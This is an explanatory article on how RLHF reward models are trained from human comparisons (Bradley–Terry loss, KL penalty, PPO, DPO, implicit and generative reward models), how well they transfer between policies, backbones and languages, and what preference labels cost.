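# Reward models for RLHF: how they are trained, whether they transfer between models and languages, and what reuse saves in human labelling

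## What is a reward model, and when would one be reused?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict how much people would like any answer to a given prompt, expressed as a single number. That number then serves as the reward for training the language model, which is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever produces the behaviour being trained.

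Reward models save human labour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) covered Atari games and simulated robots, and had people compare video clips one or two seconds long. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to score, so a network fitted to a limited number of comparisons does the scoring instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) to summaries of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) to many kinds of written instructions. The three-stage procedure in the 2022 paper became the standard form of RLHF. The paper's InstructGPT models were trained from OpenAI's language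 model GPT-3, mostly on prompts from customers trying earlier InstructGPT versions on an OpenAI test page.

A reward model already lets its owner use each human judgement many times. Reuse is harder when something around the reward model changes, because the owner then has to decide whether the old judgements still apply.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course that accompanies his textbook on RLHF, uses the example prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence".

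The first stage, pretraining, adjusts a network's parameters to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Lambert gives the usual quantity as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The pretrained model can continue any text plausibly, which is a different skill from answering. Given the prompt about the sky, it might well continue with a second exercise question, since such questions often come in lists.

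Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. People write example answers to a range of prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. The SFT model responds to the prompt with a sentence about the sky. Later steps also use this model. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised models to produce the first answers for comparison and as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model.

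A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so sampling from it twice usually gives two different texts. In an example from Lambert's *Preference Data*, one answer attributes the sky's colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and says it's physics. A person picks the first. The prompt, the two answers and the choice are recorded as a preference comparison. This record doesn't measure how good the first answer is in absolute terms. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

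Engineers build the reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts tokens, with a small layer that outputs one number. The rest of the language model is called the backbone. Training then raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, using a loss function that treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer to the second. If the trained reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.2 and the vague answer −0.3, the difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 82% that a person would prefer the Rayleigh answer. Adding 10 to both scores would not change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

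### Choosing with the score: best-of-n

The simplest way to use a reward model leaves the policy alone. Someone sends a prompt $x$, the policy produces $n$ answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,n\}} r_\theta(x, y_j)$$

Here $r_\theta(x, y_j)$ is the score of the $j$-th answer and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's parameters. If four answers about the sky score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. This is called best-of-n sampling. It takes more computation because the system must generate and score $n$ answers to every question for as long as it is in service. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, distinguishes it from a similar method that also fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers.

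### Training on the score: the reinforcement learning objective

Reinforcement learning pays once, during training, to make high-scoring answers more probable from then on. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the quantity to be maximised as

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\!\left[ r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\!\left[\log \pi_\phi(x)\right]$$

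The symbol $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first expectation is an average over prompts from a dataset $D$ and the policy's own answers. Inside it, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. Training changes $\phi$ while $\theta$ stays fixed. Human judgement enters the first expectation only through $\theta$ and the example answers used to train the SFT model, and no other term in the formula corrects the reward model's mistakes.

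The second term in the brackets is the penalty, which compares the policy with the reference, a frozen copy of the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model would have given the Rayleigh answer once in a thousand attempts and the policy now gives it once in a hundred. The ratio is 10, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalty is about 1.15, which reduces the score from 1.2 to 0.05. A smaller $\beta$ would leave more of the score and let the policy differ more from the reference.

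Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of that ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between policy and reference:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\phi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}) = \sum_y \pi_\phi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is large when the policy often produces answers that the reference would hardly ever produce, but small when the policy stops producing answers the reference would give. According to Lambert's *Regularization*, most RLHF implementations still rely on this penalty as of 2026.

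Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those in the reward model's training data, where its scores are more likely to be right. The second reason matters more for reuse, but it holds only if the reference model's answers resemble the ones people compared. If the reference has a different style, the penalty would keep the policy close to that style instead.

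The last term, with weight $\gamma$, is optional, and setting $\gamma$ to zero removes it. It rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text well. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF training had made their models somewhat worse at standard language tasks.

For that plain version the best possible policy has a known form, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

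The reference supplies the starting probabilities and the reward model reweights them. If the SFT model gave both sky answers equally often, a score gap of 1.5 with $\beta$ at 0.5 would make the better one about twenty times as likely as the other ($e^3 \approx 20$). A reward model reused with a different reference therefore yields a different policy. Errors in the score are exponentiated too, so with this $\beta$ an answer overrated by 0.5 gets about 2.7 times the weight it should have relative to a correctly scored one.

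Nobody can compute the ideal policy directly, because the sum over all possible answers is far too long. Training approaches it in small steps, most often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman and colleagues published in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Each round of PPO goes as follows. The current policy answers a batch of prompts. The reward model scores the complete answers, and the KL penalty comes off token by token. A further network, the value function, estimates how much reward was to be expected, and the surplus over that expectation is the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ of the token at position $t$. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less so, by maximising the average of

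$$\min\!\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability at the start of the round. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a good token gains nothing more once its probability has risen by a fifth. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this clipping as a cheap approximation to a trust region, a limit on how far one update may carry the policy.

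Clipping and the KL penalty both hold the policy back, but clipping limits how far it moves from the previous round, while the KL penalty depends on its total distance from the reference model. With clipping alone, the policy can still end up far from the reference model after many permitted steps.

PPO also ties the reward model to the policy through the value function, which both Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues initialized from the reward model's parameters. This works only if the reward model and the policy split text into the same tokens. A reward model borrowed from another model family can still score finished answers, but the value function will need a different starting point.

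### On-policy data, strictly and loosely

In reinforcement learning, data is on-policy when the current version of the policy produced it. The data PPO trains on is nearly on-policy. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes each iteration as collecting a new batch with the current policy and then optimising on that batch. The optimisation takes several steps, so the data is slightly out of date by the last one, and the ratio $\rho_t$ accounts for the difference.

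Human comparisons cannot meet this standard, because labelling a batch takes days or weeks and the policy would have to stay unchanged in the meantime. People who collect preference data therefore use the word more loosely. Lambert uses it for data from the current family of models. The RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* uses it somewhat more narrowly, for answers from the same edition of the model, such as the SFT checkpoint before any preference training. Answers from a model of another size in the same family would count under the first definition but probably not under the second. In practice, the word means that the answers come from the policy in training or a close relative of it.

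Lambert argues that different models write in different patterns, so comparisons from a closely related model cover the kind of answer that training will produce. He admits that the need for such data "is not well documented".

In a single training run, the answers that the reward model scores during PPO are on-policy in the strict sense, but the comparisons it was trained on are older and come from an earlier version of the policy or from another model. Ordinary RLHF already has this gap, and reusing a reward model widens it.

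### Four changes

The mildest change happens within one training run. The policy starts as the SFT model and drifts away from it as it trains. The prompts, the reference and the reward model stay the same, but the answers become less like the ones people compared. Past some point, a rising score may no longer mean better answers, which is called over-optimisation. Ouyang and colleagues describe a remedy in which they collect comparisons on the current best policy, train a new reward model, then train a new policy, and repeat. Most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, with only some from policies trained by PPO.

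Replacing the policy is a more abrupt change. When a developer switches to another language model, perhaps the next version or one from a different company, the answers differ from the first step of training. The KL penalty now uses the new policy's own SFT model as its reference, so it no longer keeps the answers close to those that people compared. How serious this is may depend on lineage, the chain of training stages from which each model descends. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are more closely related than two that share only internet training data.

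In the third case, the policy may stay the same while the reward model moves to a new backbone. A team might want a more capable network to do the scoring, or a smaller one that needs less computation. The reward model and policy don't have to be the same size. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters but used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, partly to save computation and partly because training the largest ones could be unstable. Changing the backbone raises the question of whether the choices recorded for the old reward model can be used to train a network with different pretraining.

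The language can change as well. Over 96% of the data in Ouyang and colleagues' work was English. If someone uses a reward model of that kind to improve a policy in Swahili, English is the source language, meaning the language of the comparisons, and Swahili is the target. The prompts and answers both change, even if the policy and reward model stay the same. Swahili speakers may also want something different from an answer than the original labellers did.

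These changes often happen together. A company that adopts a new multilingual model, builds its reward model on that model and launches in three more countries has made three of these changes, and the fourth begins when training starts.

### Three things to keep

"Reusing the reward model" can refer to any of three objects, and they save different amounts of work.

The checkpoint is the saved file of the reward model's parameters. Reusing it saves the most, because it requires no new labels or training, only the computation needed to score answers. Lambert notes that many teams new to RLHF use an off-the-shelf reward model to avoid collecting data from scratch. The same checkpoint can be used with a different policy, and it can at least be tried in a new language if its backbone has some command of that language. It can't be kept if the backbone changes, because it consists of parameters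 trained on the old backbone.

The comparisons are text, so a new reward model can be trained on them with any backbone. This requires another training run but no more labelling. Stiennon and colleagues kept their comparisons throughout the project, retrained on all of them after each new batch, and then published 64,832 for others to use. Comparisons can become less relevant, though. The Rayleigh answer will always be better than the vague one, but if a new policy never writes anything as poor as the vague one, the pair is little help in choosing between the answers that policy does write.

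The remaining option is to reuse only the recipe, which covers how to select prompts, how to instruct and check the labellers, which architecture and loss function to use, and how long to train. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors with a test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. A later project can copy all of this, which can help it avoid many mistakes. But the recipe contains no human judgements about answers, so the team has to pay for every comparison again.

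## How is a reward model trained from human comparisons?

The developer first chooses a backbone, the existing language model that will be trained into the reward model. Meta's researchers, in *Llama 2* (2023), started from checkpoints of their own chat model because they worried that a reward model with different knowledge could favour hallucinations (plausible but false statements). OpenAI's InstructGPT team used a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets, and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from their supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. All three candidates came from the GPT-3 family, so this result doesn't settle how much the backbone matters.

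### The scalar head

Inside a language model, each token of a text ends up as a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, which reflects that token and everything before it. The layer that predicts tokens is a large matrix, which turns this list into one number for every token in the vocabulary. In a reward model, a single list of weights $u$ takes its place, as long as the hidden representation $h$. The score is the inner product of the two:

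$$r_\theta(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

The layer that multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results is called the scalar head. It has only a few thousand weights in a model with billions of parameters, so telling answers apart depends almost entirely on the backbone, which is normally trained along with the head.

The head uses the hidden representation at the last token, usually a special end-of-text token. These language models process text in one direction, so only the last position takes the whole answer into account. Software pads the answers in a batch to equal length, which often leaves filler in the final position, so Lambert's sample code looks up where each answer ends.

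The two answers in a comparison go through the network separately, each with its own copy of the prompt. Only the loss function compares their scores. After training, the reward model can score a single answer without a second one to compare it to.

### From choices to a loss function

The network outputs scores, but the data contain only choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects the two. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and assumes that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. An item three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. Network outputs can be negative, so the strength becomes $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

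$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one. If the choices are independent of one another, the probability of all $N$ of them is a product:

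$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum. Reversing the sign turns maximisation into minimisation, and dividing by $N$ gives the average loss per comparison:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{c,i}) - r_\theta(x_i,y_{r,i})\big)$$

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a yes-or-no classifier. Here the classifier predicts which of the two answers the labeller chose.

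Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Rayleigh answer about the blue sky 1.2 and the vague answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the Rayleigh answer is $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$. If the labeller did choose it, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. Differentiating the loss with respect to each score shows what training does next:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_c} = -\sigma(r_r - r_c), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_r} = \sigma(r_r - r_c)$$

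The update pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, both with weight $\sigma(-0.8) \approx 0.31$, which is the probability the reward model had given to the opposite choice. If the labeller had picked the vague answer instead, the same two scores would give a weight of $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$.

| Labeller's choice | Chosen minus rejected score | Predicted probability of this choice | Loss | Gradient weight |
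|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh answer | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Vague answer | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |

The unexpected label gets more than twice the weight of the expected one. If the scores differed by 4, the weights would be about 0.98 for the unexpected label and 0.02 for the expected one. A confident reward model therefore learns almost nothing from pairs it already ranks as the labeller did and a great deal from pairs it ranks the other way, including those where the labeller clicked the wrong button. But the weight never exceeds 1, which limits the harm from any single bad label.

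If many people label this pair and 69% of them choose the Rayleigh answer, the upward pull on the gap ($0.69 \times 0.31$) cancels the downward pull ($0.31 \times 0.69$). The loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of votes, so it doesn't push the gap towards infinity when people disagree.

Each update also changes the scores of answers that nobody has compared. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out by how much in the simplified case where only the head changes. The score of another answer $\bar{y}$ to another prompt $\bar{x}$ changes by

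$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, \sigma(r_r - r_c)\, \langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y_c} - h_{x,y_r} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The other answer gains if its hidden representation lines up better with that of the chosen answer than with that of the rejected one. A precise explanation of why sunsets are red would probably gain from the comparison about the sky. How far a human judgement carries beyond its own pair thus depends on which answers the backbone represents as similar.

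### Why raw scores cannot be compared

Adding 10 to both sky scores left the prediction unchanged, and the same holds for any quantity $b(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

$$\big[r_\theta(x,y_c)+b(x)\big] - \big[r_\theta(x,y_r)+b(x)\big] = r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)$$

The comparisons cannot determine $b(x)$, which may differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model might score every answer about the sky near 5 and every answer about tax law near −2, even if the answers about tax are no worse. Because one set of weights scores every prompt, $b(x)$ won't vary entirely at random, but the loss doesn't penalise misleading values.

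Raw scores from two reward models can't be compared directly either. If one model gives the sky answers 1.2 and 0.4 and another gives them −6.1 and −6.9, both make the same prediction, because the gap is 0.8 in each case. Comparisons between models therefore have to use score differences within a prompt, or just which answer scores higher. Before reinforcement learning, the InstructGPT team shifted their reward model's scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. Because the shift was the same for every prompt, it did not change the differences in $b(x)$ between prompts.

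For most uses the offset $b(x)$ doesn't matter. Best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, which all share the same offset. In the formula for the ideal policy, the offset multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor $e^{b(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The offset does matter when scores are compared across prompts. Lambert describes a form of rejection sampling that pools the answers to all prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In his example with five prompts, one prompt ends up with two answers and another with none. He warns that this can favour easy prompts, and it would also favour prompts with a high $b(x)$. Meta used a similar rule in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), where an example counted as high quality if its reward model score was in the top quarter.

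Training also determines the scale of the scores only loosely. A score difference is a log odds, so vote shares could in principle set the scale, but most pairs have only one label. Once a reward model ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score lowers the loss further, so the final scale depends on when training stops. Razin and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of each model's rewards before comparing score gaps. Scale matters when a team swaps one reward model for another during RLHF, because doubling the scores halves the relative strength of the KL penalty unless the team also doubles $\beta$.

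For tasks such as mathematics, developers train outcome reward models on single answers labelled correct or incorrect. Lambert describes these models as predicting a probability of correctness at every token. That probability is meaningful without a second answer for comparison, so it has no free offset, but the method only works where an answer can be right or wrong.

### Rankings of several answers

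To collect comparisons faster, the InstructGPT team had labellers rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. When the team shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs, so a single pass trains on it eight times.

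The team solved this by putting all pairs from one prompt into the same batch and averaging their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Each answer then contributes to one update per pass, and a prompt with nine answers has the same weight as one with four. This also reduces computation, because the model only has to score nine answers to get the differences between all 36 pairs.

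The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers carry less information than 36 independent comparisons. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, the pair A and C adds nothing. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking conveys at most about 18.5 bits, whereas 36 independent choices could convey 36. The number of comparisons used to train a reward model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they came from rankings.

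The loss can also treat a ranking as a whole. In the Plackett–Luce model, which Lambert says the developers of the Starling models used, the labeller picks the best of all $K$ answers, then the best of those left, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

Three answers with scores 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3 are ranked in that order with probability $0.60 \times 0.67 \approx 0.40$. For two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

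### Strength of preference

Labellers can also record how much better the preferred answer is. Meta's labellers for Llama 2 chose from four grades, ranging from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, which is close to guessing. Labellers also agreed with one another more on the clear-cut pairs.

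To use the grades in training, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ from the score difference, larger for stronger preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

With a margin of 1, the sky example has an effective difference of −0.2 instead of 0.8, and its gradient weight rises from 0.31 to 0.55. Training keeps pushing the two scores apart even though their order is already correct. Meta found that margins improved the helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs with a clear winner. But with margins, a score gap no longer equals the log odds of a preference, so a reward model trained with them may have a different scale from one trained without them.

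Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the gains had diminished as the data grew. Meta instead used the grades to filter the data, training on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better" and discarding the rest. It also asked some labellers to improve the answer they had chosen, which produced three-way rankings with the edited answer first. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes a margin that depends on the reward model's confidence and needs no human grades.

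Discarding near-ties wastes paid-for labels, but it can also reduce noise in training. A pair with nearly equal scores has a gradient weight of about 0.5, more than an easy pair, and if its label is close to random, much of that gradient is noise.

### Why training stops after one pass

The InstructGPT team trained their reward model for one epoch (a single pass over the data), compared with 16 for their SFT models. Further passes quickly made the reward model worse on held-out comparisons, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. Meta also trained its Llama 2 reward models for one epoch, after finding that longer training led to overfitting.

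One likely reason is that each comparison provides little information. An example answer supplies a target for each of its tokens, perhaps several hundred, whereas a comparison supplies one bit. A network with billions of parameters can memorise that bit without learning why the labeller chose as they did, and then lower the loss further by widening the gap between the two answers' scores.

### The policy as its own reward model

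The formula for the ideal policy gives that policy in terms of the reward. It also works the other way round. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute. It depends only on the prompt, so it is one more offset that cancels out. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes advantage of this. It puts the expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly on comparisons:

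$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but the trained policy can itself serve as a reward model, usually called an implicit reward model. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3, a score gap of 0.8 means that training has increased the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one about 3,000-fold. For a 100-token chosen answer, an increase of about 8% in the probability of each token could account for the whole change.

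An implicit reward model can label new pairs of answers for another round of DPO, and in theory it should do as well as an explicit one with a scalar head. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested this with three instruction-tuned models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained both types on one of three preference datasets, then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on the training dataset's held-out pairs and in 95% of those on the other datasets. Across all their tests on data that differed from the training data, the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

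Two other tests each changed only one thing. In one, the prompts stayed the same but Llama 3 models wrote new answers, which is close to what happens when a developer replaces the policy. In the other, reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts were tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in both tests. Training on its labels also produced better policies. A small Gemma model initially beat GPT-4's answers 10.1% of the time. After two further rounds of DPO, this rose to 13.9% with labels from the explicit reward model and 11.1% with labels from the implicit one.

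Razin and colleagues showed that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a common explanation, that an implicit model has to learn the harder task of writing good answers. They trained both implicit and explicit models to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model was right on 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model, but generated no correct routes.

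Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that implicit reward models depend more on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores an answer through its hidden representation, which is often similar for two sentences with the same meaning. An implicit reward model computes its score from token probabilities, so training that makes "yes" more probable at the start of an answer may make "certainly" less probable there. To test this, they trained both types to prefer four phrases of agreement over four of disagreement, then reworded all eight. The explicit models ranked every reworded pair correctly. The implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance, so they had effectively learned to prefer disagreement in the new wording.

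The difference was less extreme with realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people. The explicit type did better when the test answers were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, but the implicit type did as well or better on mathematics and code. This seems at odds with Lin and colleagues' result on unfamiliar datasets, although those datasets differed in both subject and style, so wording may explain part of the gap they found. The explicit type looks safer for judging a new policy, because the new policy will often say the same things in different words. It is also simpler to reuse, since the implicit type needs two language models, the trained policy and its reference, to score an answer.

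### Reward models that write out a judgement

A generative reward model keeps the layer that predicts tokens and gives its judgement as text. The simplest kind, called LLM-as-a-judge, is an ordinary language model prompted to judge answers. In Lambert's example, the model writes an explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. Another version prompts the model to say whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as a numerical score. Razin and colleagues repeated their tests with this version and found that it behaved much like a reward model with a scalar head.

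A reasoning reward model writes out its working before it reaches a verdict, so it can redo a calculation or check the prompt's requirements one by one. A scalar head scores the text in a single pass, however hard the question is. The reasoning model's standard of judgement is also easier to change, because part of it is written in the reward model's own prompt. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes the growing popularity of rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria that a reward model checks instead of judging by a general preference.

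The disadvantage is the extra computation. PPO needs a score for every answer in every batch, and generating hundreds of tokens to score each one is far slower than a single pass. A judge that only compares pairs doesn't produce scores, and using it to rank sixteen answers could take up to 120 comparisons.

A prompted judge needs no human comparisons, so its standards come from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt. Developers can also train a generative reward model on comparisons, for instance by rewarding verdicts that match the labeller's choice. This still requires human labels, although the network may learn something different from them.

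Lambert judges that generative reward models tend to do worse than trained scalar ones on tests of reward models, but they are cheaper to set up and widely used. Gehrmann found a similar gap on a narrower task. He compared language models' verdicts on whether summaries were faithful to their source articles with human verdicts. A model trained on such judgements reached a correlation of 0.59 with the human verdicts, while the prompted models reached between 0.42 and 0.50, even when allowed to reason at length. The two reasoning models he tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time, so the models may share tendencies in judgement that people don't. Gehrmann cautions that quirks in the human labels could explain some of the gap. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

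### Objections to a single score

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number per answer can describe what people prefer. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, traces this assumption to the utility theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947. Under this theorem, a single utility function can represent someone's preferences if they satisfy a few conditions. One condition is transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF.

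No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles can arise even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three answers the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, although the winner of each pair actually gets 67% of the votes. Its average loss is 0.69, while a model that predicts each pair separately could reach 0.64.

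In this example the harm is small, and reinforcement learning wouldn't favour any of the three answers. It is harder to tell how often cycles occur in real preference data, partly because a labeller who ranks nine answers can't record a cycle, and most pairs in a large dataset share no answers with any other pair.

Labellers often disagree. Those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which makes a reward model's test accuracy harder to interpret. The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement because it predicts the probability that a person will prefer one response to another. To test whether a reward model learns more than the tastes of the people who trained it, the InstructGPT team divided its labellers into five groups, trained on four groups' comparisons and tested on the fifth's. Accuracy was 69.6% on the new group, a little below the 72.4% on the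 groups used for training. But the team had chosen its labellers partly because they agreed with the researchers' own rankings, so the groups were probably more alike than the public would be.

A probability also doesn't show why labels disagree. Suppose 70% of users always want short answers and 30% always want detailed ones. The reward model learns a gap of about 0.85 in favour of short answers, the same gap it would learn if every user chose the short answer 70% of the time. Best-of-n sampling then gives everyone the short answer, including the 30% who want detail. More labels from the same people would only make the estimate of 70% more precise. To serve both groups, the developer would need to give the reward model information about the user or use more than one reward model.

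Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two goals can conflict, as when someone asks for instructions to make a bomb. Each model was more accurate than the other on its own test set. The helpfulness model scored 63.2% on helpfulness, compared with 56.2% for the safety model, and the safety model scored 64.5% on safety, compared with 62.8% for the helpfulness model. Splitting the score this way helps with known conflicts between goals, but someone still has to decide how to combine the two scores.

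The usual defence of Bradley–Terry is that it works. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared it with several other loss functions on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons. Some alternatives did slightly better on difficult chat questions, safety or reasoning, but they lost accuracy on ordinary chat, and Bradley–Terry had the best overall balance. This is good evidence that the exact loss function isn't what limits reward models. It is weaker evidence on the objections to Bradley–Terry, because variants such as Bradley–Terry with a temperature also give each answer a single score and so can't represent preferences that form a cycle.

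His remaining objection, the one most relevant to reuse, is that preferences change over time and depend on how someone asks the question, which makes it a problem to collect a label once and train on it repeatedly. A labeller three years ago was comparing worse answers, and the same person might choose differently today even if the policy, the backbone and the language were unchanged.

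## What do human preference labels cost?

The cost of a preference comparison includes the labeller's wage, the prompt, the two answers, quality control, the vendor's margin and the comparisons the buyer later throws away. Published prices usually cover only some of these, so they differ widely and are easy to misread.

### The parts of the cost

A team can pay people to write prompts or reuse prompts from earlier chatbot conversations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, took theirs from two public collections. This saved the cost of writing prompts, but they still had to sample them by topic and language and filter out unsafe ones, partly by hand.

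Generating answers costs little. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to produce over 100,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate answers. At commercial rates, this cost \$15.56 in total. Even with a model a hundred times as expensive, each pair of answers would cost about 1.5 cents.

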